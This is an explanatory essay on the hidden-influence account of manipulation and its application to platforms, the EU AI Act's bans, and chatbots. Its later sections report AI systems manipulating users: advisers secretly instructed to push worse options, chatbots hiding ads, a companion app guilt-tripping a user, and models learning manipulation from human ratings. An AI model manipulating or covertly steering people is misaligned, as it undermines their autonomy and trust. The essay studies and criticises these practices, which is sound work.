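# Beate Roessler's account of manipulation and its application to AI systems

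## What Roessler and her co-authors mean by manipulation

Beate Roessler is a philosopher known for her work on privacy and autonomy. She held the chair of ethics in Amsterdam until she retired in 2025, according to the University of Amsterdam's profile *Prof. dr. B. (Beate) Roessler*. In 2019 she published two papers on manipulation with Daniel Susser, then at Pennsylvania State University and the first author of both, and Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech. They set out their view in full in a law review article, *Online Manipulation*, and more briefly, for policymakers, in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*.

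Roessler and her co-authors had particular scandals in mind. Newspapers had reported that Facebook could tell when teenagers were at their lowest, that Uber steered its drivers with psychological tricks, and that the political advertising firm Cambridge Analytica had profiled millions of voters. Many people called these practices manipulation, and scholars often called them both manipulation and persuasion. Roessler and her co-authors wanted to know what it means to call something manipulation. Their answer, the hidden-influence account, is that to manipulate someone is to impose a covert influence on their decision-making. The account's main task is to explain what counts as covert and why covertness should matter so much.

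### Persuasion and coercion

The account first distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion. Susser and colleagues illustrate these two with the manager of a car dealership who wants her sales staff to work late. She can argue that shoppers stay out longer on summer evenings, so late shifts will bring more commissions. If that fails, she can offer overtime pay. Both are rational persuasion, because she openly gives her staff reasons or incentives to weigh and leaves the decision to them. If she instead threatens to fire anyone who goes home, she is using coercion, which means openly removing every acceptable option but one.

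Persuasion and coercion are close to moral opposites, but both leave a person's capacity for conscious decision intact, and the account depends on this similarity. Coercion takes away options, but a threat works only on people who can see that one option is left and act on it. They can also say later why they did it.

Roessler and her co-authors describe manipulation as interference with a person's capacity to make decisions. The manipulator steers the person's decision-making towards his own ends, and the person does not quite know afterwards why they acted. They say this leaves people feeling played, whereas coercion leaves them feeling used.

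### Two martinis

Roessler and her co-authors reject the natural idea that manipulation bypasses reason. Robert Noggle, whose theory they treat as the most systematic rival to theirs, holds something close to it. He thinks a manipulator pushes people's beliefs, desires or emotions away from the ideal, so that they believe what is false, want what they have no reason to want, or feel what does not fit the situation. Roessler and her co-authors argue against this with two stories about drinking.

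Suppose you love martinis but shouldn't drink. Your friends, who would feel like drunks if they drank without you, keep putting the finest martinis in front of you until you have one. They have made you want something you shouldn't, so on Noggle's theory this looks like manipulation. Roessler and her co-authors think it clearly isn't, because you could see what your friends were doing. If you could have resisted, your friends persuaded you with bad reasons, and if you couldn't, they coerced you.

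Now suppose you are planning an evening of drinking that you agree you should skip. Different friends know that you worry about your weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them. You read the articles and decide not to drink. This time the influence led you to the better decision, but Roessler and her co-authors say your friends still manipulated you. You thought the decision was your own, and you would feel differently about it if you found out why you had come across the articles.

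The stories differ in whether you know about the influence. If you know that somebody wants you to do something, you can consider that fact when you deliberate, and discount the influence or resist it. You can't do that with an influence you don't know about. So the test for manipulation is whether you are aware of the influence, which is a separate question from whether you respond to it rationally. The martini parade moves you irrationally without manipulating you. Susser and colleagues describe someone who gets a partner to clean the house by lying about a mother's visit. The partner reasons correctly from a false premise but is still manipulated.

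The verdict on the parade is the less convincing of the two. It implies that friends with a tray of drinks coerce you if you are weak-willed enough, which stretches the word a long way. Several philosophers also think that open temptation can be manipulative, an objection that matters a great deal for chatbots.

### The exact conditions

Strictly speaking, hiddenness is the only feature that the influence must have. Susser and colleagues treat the other typical features as follows:

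- **Exploiting a vulnerability** is the means. A vulnerability is any cognitive, emotional or other weakness in how someone decides, and playing on it is how manipulators get a hidden influence to work.
- **Targeting**, which is fitting the influence to the vulnerabilities of a particular person, makes things worse. It makes the influence more effective, but a hidden influence aimed at everyone alike still counts.

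The shorter paper includes exploitation and targeting in its definition of manipulation, which makes the definition look more demanding than it is. The law review article explicitly states that neither is necessary.

Somebody must also *intend* the influence to be hidden. Roessler and her co-authors defend this condition in one paragraph. They argue that the word "manipulation" brings a manipulator to mind, and that people already know that causes outside their awareness shape what they do. Accidental hidden influences would therefore probably not damage a person's sense of authorship, meaning their sense that they make their own decisions for reasons they recognise. But people don't expect deliberate meddling. They assume, and ought to be able to assume, that they are not living on the set of *The Truman Show*. This defence is thin, given that the condition later determines whether AI systems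 can manipulate people without anyone intending it.

To deceive people is to give them false beliefs. Nearly all deception is manipulation, because it exploits people's lack of information. But people can also manipulate others by framing the truth misleadingly, or without changing their beliefs at all. For example, someone whose partner still feels guilty about something from last week might bring it up in an unrelated argument to wear them down.

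Nudges are harder to classify. The term, from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, covers changes to choice architecture (how options are selected, ordered and presented) that steer people predictably without forbidding anything or much changing the incentives. Roessler and her co-authors count a nudge as manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a vulnerability. Nutrition labels are clearly not manipulative by this test. Minnesota's campaign telling people that 90% of their fellow citizens pay their taxes is plausibly manipulative, even though the figure was true, because the state may have hidden the message's purpose.

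Roessler and her co-authors call manipulation a "success concept", which they explain by comparing lying with deceiving. Whether a man lied depends only on what he said, but whether he deceived anyone also depends on what his listeners came to believe. Like deception, manipulation happens only if the influence has an effect, in this case on the target's decision-making process. It need not change the decision, since the target might have done the same thing anyway.

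Proving that in a real case requires knowing one party's intentions and the other's state of mind, which is often hopeless. So Roessler and her co-authors focus on manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation, whether or not they succeed. This makes the account far more usable for a regulator, who can study the strategy without interviewing its victims. But intention still matters, because they say that to investigate such a practice, we should ask whether the influencer was *trying* to conceal it. That is a different question from what a reasonable person would expect.

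### What has to be hidden

Sunstein thinks hiddenness is a bad criterion for manipulation because nobody can say what makes an influence open. People are never aware of everything that shapes their decisions. If a government orders graphic health warnings on cigarette packs, must it also explain how they work psychologically for their influence to count as open?

Susser and colleagues reply that people rely on assumptions that usually hold. Anyone who sees such a warning can roughly work out that the health authorities want people to stop smoking and are using both information and disgust to get them to. That is enough for the influence to be open. But suppose it came out that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to introduce the warnings, hoping to move people from smoking to drinking. The packs would look the same and affect smokers in the same way, but the influence would have been hidden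 because it defeated an assumption on which people could usually rely.

This is a good answer to Sunstein's example, and it shows that the purpose of an influence can matter more than its mechanism. But it leaves open how much someone must grasp to have a rough understanding. In the shorter paper, Susser and colleagues find it plausibly manipulative for a cafeteria to put healthy food at eye level, because the placement is meant to work outside people's awareness. But a diner who thought about it could probably guess why the salad is there about as easily as a smoker can explain the warning.

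Roessler and her co-authors also object to Sunstein's own definition, which calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently" engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. How much engagement is sufficient is a question about values. This creates a problem when Sunstein allows that hidden manipulation might be justified to stop a kidnapping. If it was justified, then presumably the kidnapper's capacity for reflection was sufficiently engaged, so he wasn't manipulated. The hidden-influence account avoids this problem because it holds that the police manipulate the kidnapper and do him a real harm, but may be right to do so.

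### The harm to autonomy

Manipulation harms autonomy, the capacity to make one's own choices. Philosophers often divide autonomy into a competency condition (you can deliberate, form intentions and act on them) and an authenticity condition (you can endorse your reasons as your own). Roessler and her co-authors argue that hidden influence damages both. You can't deliberate competently about a choice if somebody has secretly arranged the setting in which you make it, and you can't really endorse the result as your own.

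Roessler and her co-authors accept that outside influences shape everyone's decisions. They borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that an autonomous person is only *part* author of their life. Nor do people have to reflect on every step they take, as long as they could give a rough account of their reasons if asked, and endorse them.

It follows that even well-meaning manipulation does harm. Susser and colleagues imagine a manipulator who subtly gets his target to eat better and exercise, for the target's own good. The target ends up healthier but doesn't understand why he changed. If a bad habit you had fought all your life vanished overnight, you would be glad, but you would badly want to know what had happened. On this view, being tricked out of money is also a serious harm, but it derives from the loss of control over one's decisions, because people who can't govern their own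 decisions can't look after their interests either. Susser and colleagues extend the worry to democracy, which depends on citizens making up their own minds. They accept that a large enough benefit, such as saving a life, could outweigh the harm.

Roessler and her co-authors offer little to persuade a reader who cares only about outcomes. They rely on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's remark that he wants to choose his own furniture even if a decorator would do it better, which is more an appeal to something most people recognise than an argument.

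Roessler and her co-authors have more difficulty separating manipulation from ordinary social pressure. Girls who hear that women are "better suited" to other careers may turn away from engineering without realizing why. They say this is not the kind of manipulation they mean, mainly because online manipulation targets individuals using information about each of them. But on their account, manipulation doesn't require targeting. They could have made the distinction more clearly by relying on the requirement that someone intend the influence to be hidden.

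### Facebook, Cambridge Analytica and Uber

One of the three cases Susser and colleagues assess comes from a Facebook strategy document that leaked to an Australian newspaper in 2017. According to the newspaper's report, the company could monitor posts, pictures and activity in real time to work out when users as young as fourteen felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure", and advertisers could use this to reach them. Susser and colleagues call the practice manipulative "beyond any doubt". It is designed to exploit a vulnerability, it targets individuals, and few of the teenagers would know why they were seeing that advertisement at that moment. Facebook denied doing this, and it remains unclear whether it ever did.

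Cambridge Analytica obtained its data through a personality quiz. A few hundred thousand people took it, and a Facebook feature that also exposed their friends' accounts brought the total to as many as 87 million. The firm then set out to fit political messages to each voter's personality or, in the words of one of its founders, to target their "inner demons". Voters had little reason to suspect that the advertisements were tailored to them, so this too was a manipulative practice. Roessler and her co-authors say it seems "incontrovertible" that the firm's efforts had some effect, but their evidence doesn't support such a strong claim. They cite the firm's own boasts and an experiment in which advertisements tailored to personality won more clicks and purchases. Their judgment that the practice was manipulative doesn't depend on whether it worked.

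Uber is the most instructive case because Roessler and her co-authors call only one of three of its practices manipulative. That practice is the use of "heat maps" that mixed current demand with predicted demand, and so misled drivers about where fares were high. The second practice, lining up the next ride before the current one has finished, may well exploit people's need for time to decide, but drivers can see what the app is doing. The third is showing messages when a driver tries to log off ("you're $10 away from making $330!"), which play on a known weakness for meeting arbitrary goals. If Uber secretly timed these messages to the days when a driver's bills came due, the authors' judgment could change. Many drivers would probably call all three practices manipulative. Roessler and her co-authors reply that pressure may be objectionable on other grounds, but that feeling pressured isn't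 the same as being tricked.

### From platforms to machine learning

Manipulation can happen without computers, but Roessler and her co-authors think digital technology makes it much easier. Constant surveillance reveals people's vulnerabilities, including some they don't know they have, because a company can compare them with millions of others. Digital platforms then let the company use what it has learned. Unlike a billboard, which is the same for everyone who drives past, an app can change its layout for each user and send a notification when that user is most likely to give in. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls this "hypernudging".

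Roessler and her co-authors' last point is about what they call mediation. They argue that people look through a familiar device as they look through a pair of glasses, attending to what it shows them and forgetting that it is there, so technology is already, in a sense, hidden. This conclusion is a bit hasty, because their own definition of manipulation requires someone to hide an influence from you, and forgetting about your phone is not the same thing. But people's inattention to their devices does suggest why it would be easy to hide an influence in one.

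Susser applies these ideas to artificial intelligence in *Invisible Influence*, a January 2019 conference paper that builds on a draft of the joint article. He focuses on systems that influence the decisions people make for themselves, whereas most of the ethical debate at the time concerned algorithms that make decisions *about* people, such as who gets a loan. He asks what would happen if Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria were arranged differently for every person who walked in. That would be hard with real food, but websites and apps do it all the time, and machine learning lets them do it using what they have gathered about each visitor. He calls these systems adaptive choice architectures.

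One of his examples is Garmin Connect, an app that works with fitness trackers. When it detected that a user had walked less than usual, it showed a graph of the decline next to a list of healthy work habits, one of which was a disguised advertisement for a $40 sleep programme. This everyday product combined hidden influence, personal data and a well-chosen moment.

Susser makes three recommendations for such systems. Designers should sometimes give up a smooth experience so that users notice the system at work. Firms should disclose that they use these tools, why they use them, and how the tools work. And the law should hold firms to a strict duty of care, because they profit from working against their users, who are unlikely to catch them. He admits that it is hard to assign responsibility when a huge team builds a product and no single person feels answerable for its effects. Still, the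 systems he describes always have people behind them who want something from the user. He does not discuss systems that come to influence users in hidden ways that none of their makers intended.

Susser has kept working on the subject. In *Measuring Automated Influence*, Susser and Grimaldi extend it to recommender systems and call for ethicists to work more closely with the researchers who measure such effects. Roessler's publication list at the University of Amsterdam includes no title on manipulation by AI, and her chapter in Roessler and Steeves's *Being Human in the Digital World* (2025) is about how human beings differ from robots.

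## The account as a test of the EU ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose and prohibits a few uses. Two of the four prohibitions in Article 5 of the European Commission's 2021 proposal concerned manipulation. The first covered AI systems that deploy subliminal techniques, and the second covered systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a specific group due to age or physical or mental disability (Cohen 2023, *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*). Both applied only to systems used "in order to" materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that caused, or was likely to cause, physical or psychological harm. The Commission said these systems had a significant potential to manipulate people, but it did not define manipulation.

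Suppose a betting app uses a model to predict when an adult customer is least able to stop, and offers him a free bet at those moments. He sees the offer but doesn't know why it came at that moment, and over a few months he loses his savings. On the hidden-influence account, this is clearly manipulative. The 2021 draft probably wouldn't have banned it, because the offer isn't subliminal and the customer isn't a child, elderly or disabled. Losing money is also neither a physical nor a psychological harm, though the distress it causes might be.

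### Hidden content and hidden intent

Tegan Cohen, a law lecturer at Queensland University of Technology, uses the hidden-influence account to explain why the draft would miss such cases. She prefers it to definitions that depend on whether an influence "sufficiently" engages someone's reflection, or is socially acceptable, because those definitions leave too much to the judgment of whoever applies them.

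Cohen's main argument relies on the philosopher Radim Bělohrad's distinction between the content of an influence and the intent behind it. Flashing pictures of cancerous lungs for a millisecond during a film hides both, since viewers can't work out the purpose of a picture they never notice. A graphic warning on a cigarette packet hides neither, but if a tobacco company pays social media influencers to include cigarettes in their posts, teenagers see the cigarettes without recognising the company's purpose. Bělohrad and Cohen think that hidden intent is what makes an influence manipulative, which fits Roessler and her co-authors' example of cigarette warnings secretly sponsored by the alcohol lobby. The draft EU ban, however, covered only techniques that hide their content.

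Cohen doesn't think machine learning makes subliminal messages much more dangerous, but it does let a manipulator find a particular person's weaknesses and adjust to their reactions without tiring. It also lets advertising systems match adverts to millions of people in less than a second. Because people see different adverts, they can't warn each other as shoppers do about prices ending in 99 cents.

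She also doubts that a ban on subliminal techniques could work. The evidence that they change behaviour is mixed, and once somebody notices a hidden picture, it is arguably no longer subliminal. The threshold of perception varies between people and can shift in the same person with tiredness or hunger. A legal standard based on the average person would give less protection to people with poor sight or hearing, while one based on each individual could make a firm liable because a customer happened to be distracted. Some techniques are hard to classify. Cohen describes an airline website that preselects a paid seat and mentions the free option in small print at the bottom of the page. Travellers can see the small print, but the design draws their attention elsewhere.

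Cohen's objection to the other ban is simpler and stronger. The draft treated some groups as vulnerable and assumed that everyone else could look after themselves if they had enough information. But machine learning helps manipulators because it can find weaknesses in people outside those groups. The betting customer's weakness shows in how he behaves late at night, not in his age or health. Cohen wants the law to treat everyone as potentially vulnerable.

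The Commission answered that other EU laws already ensure adults are "properly informed" and free to refuse profiling. Cohen replies that people agree to data collection long before anyone uses the data to manipulate them, and can't foresee that use. Even refusing may not protect them, because a model trained on data from people who shared it can make inferences about those who didn't.

She would restrict AI systems that try to change a person's behaviour by using weaknesses inferred from that person's data. She would not restrict broader techniques, or apps that people choose for their own goals. Someone who wants to drink less could agree to an app's text messages, as long as the app explained its methods and used the data for nothing else. This is a sensible scope for a law, but it is narrower than the account she starts from, which doesn't require manipulation to be targeted.

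### "Often hidden influence"

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, had made a similar criticism a year earlier. In its *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2022), the policy researcher Risto Uuk imagines a system that uses sensors to infer when someone last filled their water bottle, and shows them a Coca-Cola advert when they are thirsty. They may not realise that the advert was timed to their thirst, but they can see it, so the draft ban wouldn't apply.

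The institute asked lawmakers to drop the word "subliminal" and cover any manipulative technique. It also asked them to add societal harm, such as damage to democracy, because a practice can hurt a society while doing only modest harm to each individual. It reported that the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) wanted to remove the words "in order to". BEUC argued that these words required proof of intent, but AI could cause manipulative harm unintentionally.

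The paper cites Roessler and her co-authors only once, for the point that AI systems can infer people's traits and personalise content. It relies on an encyclopedia article by Robert Noggle, their main rival, for the characteristics of manipulation. The paper's table of these characteristics includes "often hidden influence", along with pressure, trickery and disregard for the target's interests. The word "often" means that influence can be manipulative without being hidden. One of the institute's examples is gig economy drivers urged to keep working after their shift ends. Roessler and her co-authors decided that almost the same practice at Uber wasn't manipulative, because it wasn't hidden.

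Elsewhere the paper comes closer to the view of Roessler and her co-authors, using the same test they apply to nudges. It says, without giving a source, that nutrition labels are not manipulative because they are neither hidden nor meant to exploit anyone.

### The final wording

Lawmakers kept the word "subliminal" but widened both bans considerably. The table compares Cohen's description of the draft with the current text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

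| | 2021 draft | Current text |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques, Article 5(1)(a) | Subliminal | Subliminal, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" |
| Vulnerabilities, Article 5(1)(b) | Those of a group, due to age or physical or mental disability | Those of a person or group, due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Distorted behaviour | Must be the aim | May be the objective or the effect |
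| Changed decision | No separate condition | Article 5(1)(a) only: a less informed decision that the person would not otherwise have taken |
| Harm | Physical or psychological | Significant harm, with no limit on the kind |

The Council presidency had proposed adding people's economic or social situation as early as 2021. Cohen said that this didn't affect her analysis, which makes sense because it only adds another group.

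Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Amendments in July 2026 left them unchanged and added prohibitions on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The new prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) by the law firm Abreu Advogados.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the fullest official explanation of the bans. The Commission published this text in February 2025 and formally adopted guidelines in July, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

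The betting app would probably be illegal under Article 5(1)(a) as the European Commission reads it. The Commission understands purposefully manipulative techniques as those meant to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy. One of its examples is an AI system that tailors messages to an individual's vulnerabilities. It also says that a system manipulates consumers if it secretly infers their emotions to offer them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. The betting app does much the same. Financial loss now counts as harm. When manipulation is highly personalised, authorities may consider its effect on a specific individual as well as on an average one.

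This meets much of Cohen's objection, but Article 5(1)(b) still defines vulnerability by group. It might protect the customer if he were deep in debt, which the Commission accepts can count as a socio-economic situation, but not if he were merely lonely, since anyone can be lonely. The Commission says that exploiting such weaknesses may instead fall under Article 5(1)(a).

The company's best defence might be Recital 29 of the Act. A recital is an introductory passage that explains an EU law but doesn't set rules itself. Under this one, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. That covers ordinary advertising, but it would be hard to justify applying it to a model built to find the moments when a gambler can't stop.

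There is little evidence that the hidden-influence account shaped the Act. Where the European Commission explains manipulative techniques and distinguishes them from persuasion, it cites computer scientists on how AI systems learn to manipulate, but neither of the 2019 papers. A more obvious model for the legal wording is the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which already prohibited practices likely to make consumers take decisions they wouldn't otherwise have taken. The Commission recommends the directive as a guide to interpreting the ban. The account is useful for judging the Act whether or not it influenced the drafting.

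### Harm and changed decisions

The biggest difference between the law and the account is that the law requires significant harm. For Roessler and her co-authors, losing authorship of a decision is a harm in itself. The European Commission also says the bans exist to protect autonomy, but it holds that they do not cover manipulative systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm.

One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission says the ban doesn't cover it, because any discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. If the users haven't agreed to those techniques, this is very close to the case in which someone secretly gets another person to eat better. Roessler and her co-authors would say that the chatbot harms its users by manipulating them, even if the benefits justify it. The Commission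 adds that there are "no hidden attempts to influence decision-making beyond promoting healthy habits", which seems inconsistent with using subliminal techniques, since these influence people without their noticing.

The answer under the account would be different if the users had knowingly agreed to the techniques. The Commission also gives the example of an app that teaches languages through subliminal techniques. It says such an app isn't manipulative if the app is open about its methods and users freely consent. The law and the account agree here because the users know what is influencing them, even though they can't perceive each stimulus.

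There are good reasons for a harm threshold. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission says such severe penalties call for a narrow reading. Roessler and her co-authors don't argue that every manipulative act should be illegal. EU consumer law, which has no threshold of significant harm, may also cover less serious cases. If the betting app cost its customer only €20, he would still have been manipulated, but that loss alone would hardly be significant. The Commission does consider how many people a practice affects and whether its effects accumulate, so small losses might count if there were enough of them.

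Political manipulation is harder to fit into the law. Cohen points out that someone manipulated into voting a certain way loses authorship of their vote, perhaps without suffering any physical or psychological harm. The text no longer limits the kinds of harm that count, and Article 5(1)(a) also mentions harm to groups. But lawmakers did not add societal harm to the article, although the Future of Life Institute had asked them to, and the European Commission mostly treats societal harm as something that may accompany harm to individuals. So it is uncertain whether the ban would cover a campaign like Cambridge Analytica's, one of the cases the account was written to explain.

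Article 5(1)(a) also requires a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken, which the account does not require. Under the account, the app would still have manipulated the betting customer even though he might have carried on anyway. The difference is smaller in practice, because the Commission doesn't require proof that behaviour changed. The technique only has to be capable of distorting behaviour, given what is known about the system and its users. This resembles the account's idea of a manipulative practice.

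### Intention and awareness

In other respects the law is wider than the account. Roessler and her co-authors say that somebody must intend the influence to be hidden, whereas under the current text of the law a system's effect on behaviour can be enough. The European Commission says the ban covers AI systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". A system might learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people rated its answers more highly when it used them.

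Suppose the betting company had only set its model the goal of keeping customers playing longer, and the model had determined when to send the offers. If nobody at the company knew, the hidden-influence account leaves it unclear who manipulated the customer. The law could still apply, but the Commission makes an exception for "merely incidental" manipulation, provided that the company has taken appropriate steps to prevent any reasonably likely significant harm. Whether the law applies therefore depends less on what the company wanted than on what it should have foreseen and prevented.

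This rule is sensible but doesn't fit the article's wording very well. The article refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, and a company could argue that a technique nobody chose has no purpose. The Commission replies that the system itself may deploy the technique and that the system's objectives may be implicit, but the Court of Justice might not agree.

The law also goes beyond hidden influence. The article doesn't require purposefully manipulative techniques to be hidden, and Recital 29 includes techniques that people notice but "are not able to control or resist". Article 5(1)(b) doesn't mention awareness at all. The European Commission gives the example of a toy that offers children praise and digital rewards for increasingly dangerous challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. A child may understand that the toy is encouraging them to climb, but the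 Commission still thinks it exploits their curiosity and love of rewards.

The Commission's reading of "subliminal" is also surprisingly broad. It includes misdirection, which would cover Cohen's airline website, and techniques whose workings people don't understand. Taken literally, the second category would cover many ordinary influences. Roessler and her co-authors avoid this problem by requiring only that people roughly understand how a technique works.

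Suppose the betting company adds a clear notice: "We send you free bets when our model predicts that you will find it hardest to stop." The customer understands it and still can't resist the next offer. On the hidden-influence account, the company is no longer manipulating him. If he really couldn't resist, it has coerced him, as the friends with the martinis did. Under the Act, the notice might make little difference, because he still can't control his response and loses his savings.

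The Commission isn't entirely consistent about this. When it distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, it comes close to Roessler's account and says that manipulation involves covert techniques "in most cases" and that people being persuaded know about the attempt. But it also says that the distortion of behaviour prohibited by Article 5(1)(a) involves "a degree of coercion, manipulation, or deception". A regulator can therefore act against the betting company without deciding whether its open offers are manipulation or coercion.

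## Whether a chatbot's influence must be hidden to be manipulative

Chatbots often pressure people openly, so anyone who applies the hidden-influence account to them has to decide whether open pressure can be manipulation. Suppose Ruth uses a companion app, which offers conversation with an artificial friend or partner. One night she tells it that she is going to bed, and it replies that it will be lonely without her and that she always leaves so early. She feels guilty and stays for another half hour. Ruth read the whole message, so if manipulation must be hidden, it isn't obvious that anyone has manipulated her.

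### Why hiding matters

The argument that influence must be hidden to be manipulative is strongest when people ask a chatbot for advice. Customers discount what a car salesman says about his cars because they know what he wants. Chatbot users often can't make this adjustment, however carefully they read, because a reply written to help them can look just like one written to sell them something.

Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues tested hidden influence by AI advisers in an experiment with 233 people, summarised in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). Participants rated four options for an everyday decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had secret instructions to promote an option that the researchers had deliberately made worse.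 These advisers multiplied the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight. Yet between 76% and 87% of participants called them helpful, not very far below the figures for a neutral adviser (97.5% for financial decisions and 87.2% for emotional ones).

Users also can't tell whether a chatbot is manipulating them from how pleasant the conversation is. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Participants rated the models that argued for the conspiracy as more informative and collaborative than those that argued against it.

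Advertising gives companies a motive to hide their aims. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, warn about chatbots that work personalised adverts into their answers without disclosing them, so users don't know that a recommendation has a commercial purpose.

### What a chatbot would have to hide

The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024), points out that the account is of little use to designers until someone specifies what must stay hidden. It could be the fact that a machine wrote the message, the message's aim, how the system tailored it, or the psychological mechanism it relies on, and each would require a different disclosure rule.

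If hiding an AI's involvement were enough to make a text manipulative, every unlabelled piece of AI writing would be manipulative, as Klenk notes. That would presumably include an accurate bus timetable. Requiring chatbots to carry a label saying "you are talking to an AI" may also do little to protect people. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people assume that an AI's position is fixed, so they see little point in arguing with it.

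Disclosing the aim fits the account better. It also distinguished the honest cigarette warnings from those the alcohol lobby secretly sponsored. But disclosure doesn't always weaken the influence. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs, and some of them were told beforehand that it would try to persuade them. Their belief still fell by 9.1 points on average, and the experiment detected no loss of effect from the warning. This result isn't a problem for Roessler and her co-authors, because people who know exactly what the AI is trying to do can still find good evidence convincing.

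Tailoring is harder to disclose usefully. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people in virtual reality headsets argue with a chatbot that sometimes secretly received data on their heart rate and pupil size. Before the researchers revealed this, participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data. Afterwards the gap shrank to 0.33 points, but the revelation always came halfway through the session, so the gap may have shrunk because participants were getting tired. The researchers found no evidence that sensing changed participants' attitudes any less once they knew about it. Users can't learn from a general notice about sensors which reply the system adapted to their pulse, or how. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend letting users inspect the adaptation and offering a mode that ignores the sensors.

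A rule requiring disclosure of the mechanisms behind a chatbot's influence would be the most demanding, because companies would have to explain the psychology of every sentence. On the hidden-influence account, influence is not hidden if the user roughly understands how it works.

So the aim is the best candidate for what is hidden, but aims can be more or less specific. Ruth surely knows that the company behind her companion wants to make money, but she may not know that it keeps messages about loneliness because they make people stay. She would learn nothing new from a disclosure of only the general aim.

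### Klenk's objections

Klenk made his main criticisms of the account in an earlier article, *(Online) manipulation* (2021), and added to them in 2024. He thinks that using hiddenness as the test for manipulation includes some influence that isn't manipulative, misses some that is, and puts the burden of defence on the wrong person.

He argues that it counts too much as manipulation, because psychologists have found that many decisions come from unconscious processes that often seem legitimate. He also mentions a nurse who assists at your operation and influences what happens to you without your noticing. These examples barely weaken the account, because Roessler and her co-authors require somebody to intend the influence to be hidden, and the nurse isn't hiding anything. The objection would be much stronger if they dropped that requirement, as they might have to for some AI systems.

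Examples of open manipulation are more troubling. Klenk's 2021 article borrows one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father keeps telling her that he and her mother will be "sick with fear" if she goes. He knows this will make her feel guilty, and she cancels. In another example, from Gorin, two colleagues are up for the same promotion and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. Her rival drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, "making no secret of his intentions", until she relapses. Klenk thinks the rival is clearly manipulating her, though the case closely resembles the martini story, in which Roessler and her co-authors think the friends clearly aren't manipulating anyone.

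Klenk's own example is closer to AI. Zaire, who works in online marketing and is about to turn 30, starts seeing adverts for baby products. She knows exactly why and tries to ignore them. She had no plans to have children, but she begins to have doubts. Klenk thinks the adverts manipulate her, and he finds it particularly pernicious that they work even though she understands them. The philosopher Allen Wood reacts similarly to advertising that manipulates people without deceiving them, calling it "more appalling than reassuring". If manipulation must be hidden, Wood is confused about what the word means as well as wrong about such advertising, which is hard to believe.

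In 2024 Klenk added two examples, an estate agent who bakes cookies before a viewing so that the house smells like home, and the "roach motel", a subscription that is easy to start and exhausting to cancel. The roach motel is a weaker example because a customer who gives up on cancelling knows what stopped her; the company has just made leaving harder. If there was manipulation, it arguably happened when she signed up without knowing how hard it would be to leave.

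The objection about burden starts from an odd consequence of the account. If a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride by asking what his colleagues would think of him in that car, and the buyer sees through the trick, the account implies that there was no manipulation. Klenk thinks manipulation should depend on what the salesman did, not on how the victim reacted. The account also suggests that victims who could have spotted the trick are partly at fault, and it encourages governments to teach people to spot manipulation, which is politically easier than regulating the companies responsible.

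Roessler and her co-authors answer most of this objection well with their idea of a manipulative practice, which lets a regulator act against a salesman even if a particular buyer saw through him. Defining manipulation as hidden also doesn't give people a duty to detect it, just as defining murder as killing doesn't give people a duty to avoid being killed. Klenk's political worry about what governments will do is more persuasive, because disclosure rules leave users to read the label and resist the influence themselves.

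### Two ways to defend the account

Roessler and her co-authors would say of the open cases, as they do of the martinis, that either the target freely acted on a bad reason or the pressure was great enough to amount to coercion. Klenk calls this the demarcation dilemma and considers it the best argument that manipulation must be hidden. If someone sees an influence and goes along with it willingly, it is hard to explain what was wrong with it, and if they go along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. He avoids the dilemma by defining manipulation broadly enough that coercion may be one form of it, which gives up a distinction most people want to keep.

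The reply works reasonably well for Janice. Her parents' fear is a reason to stay at home, though perhaps not a good one, and she acted on it. The reply works badly for the recovering alcoholic. Her rival didn't coerce her, since she could still say no, but "she freely acted on a bad reason" leaves out most of what he did to her. People can be partly free to resist, but the dilemma allows for only two possibilities.

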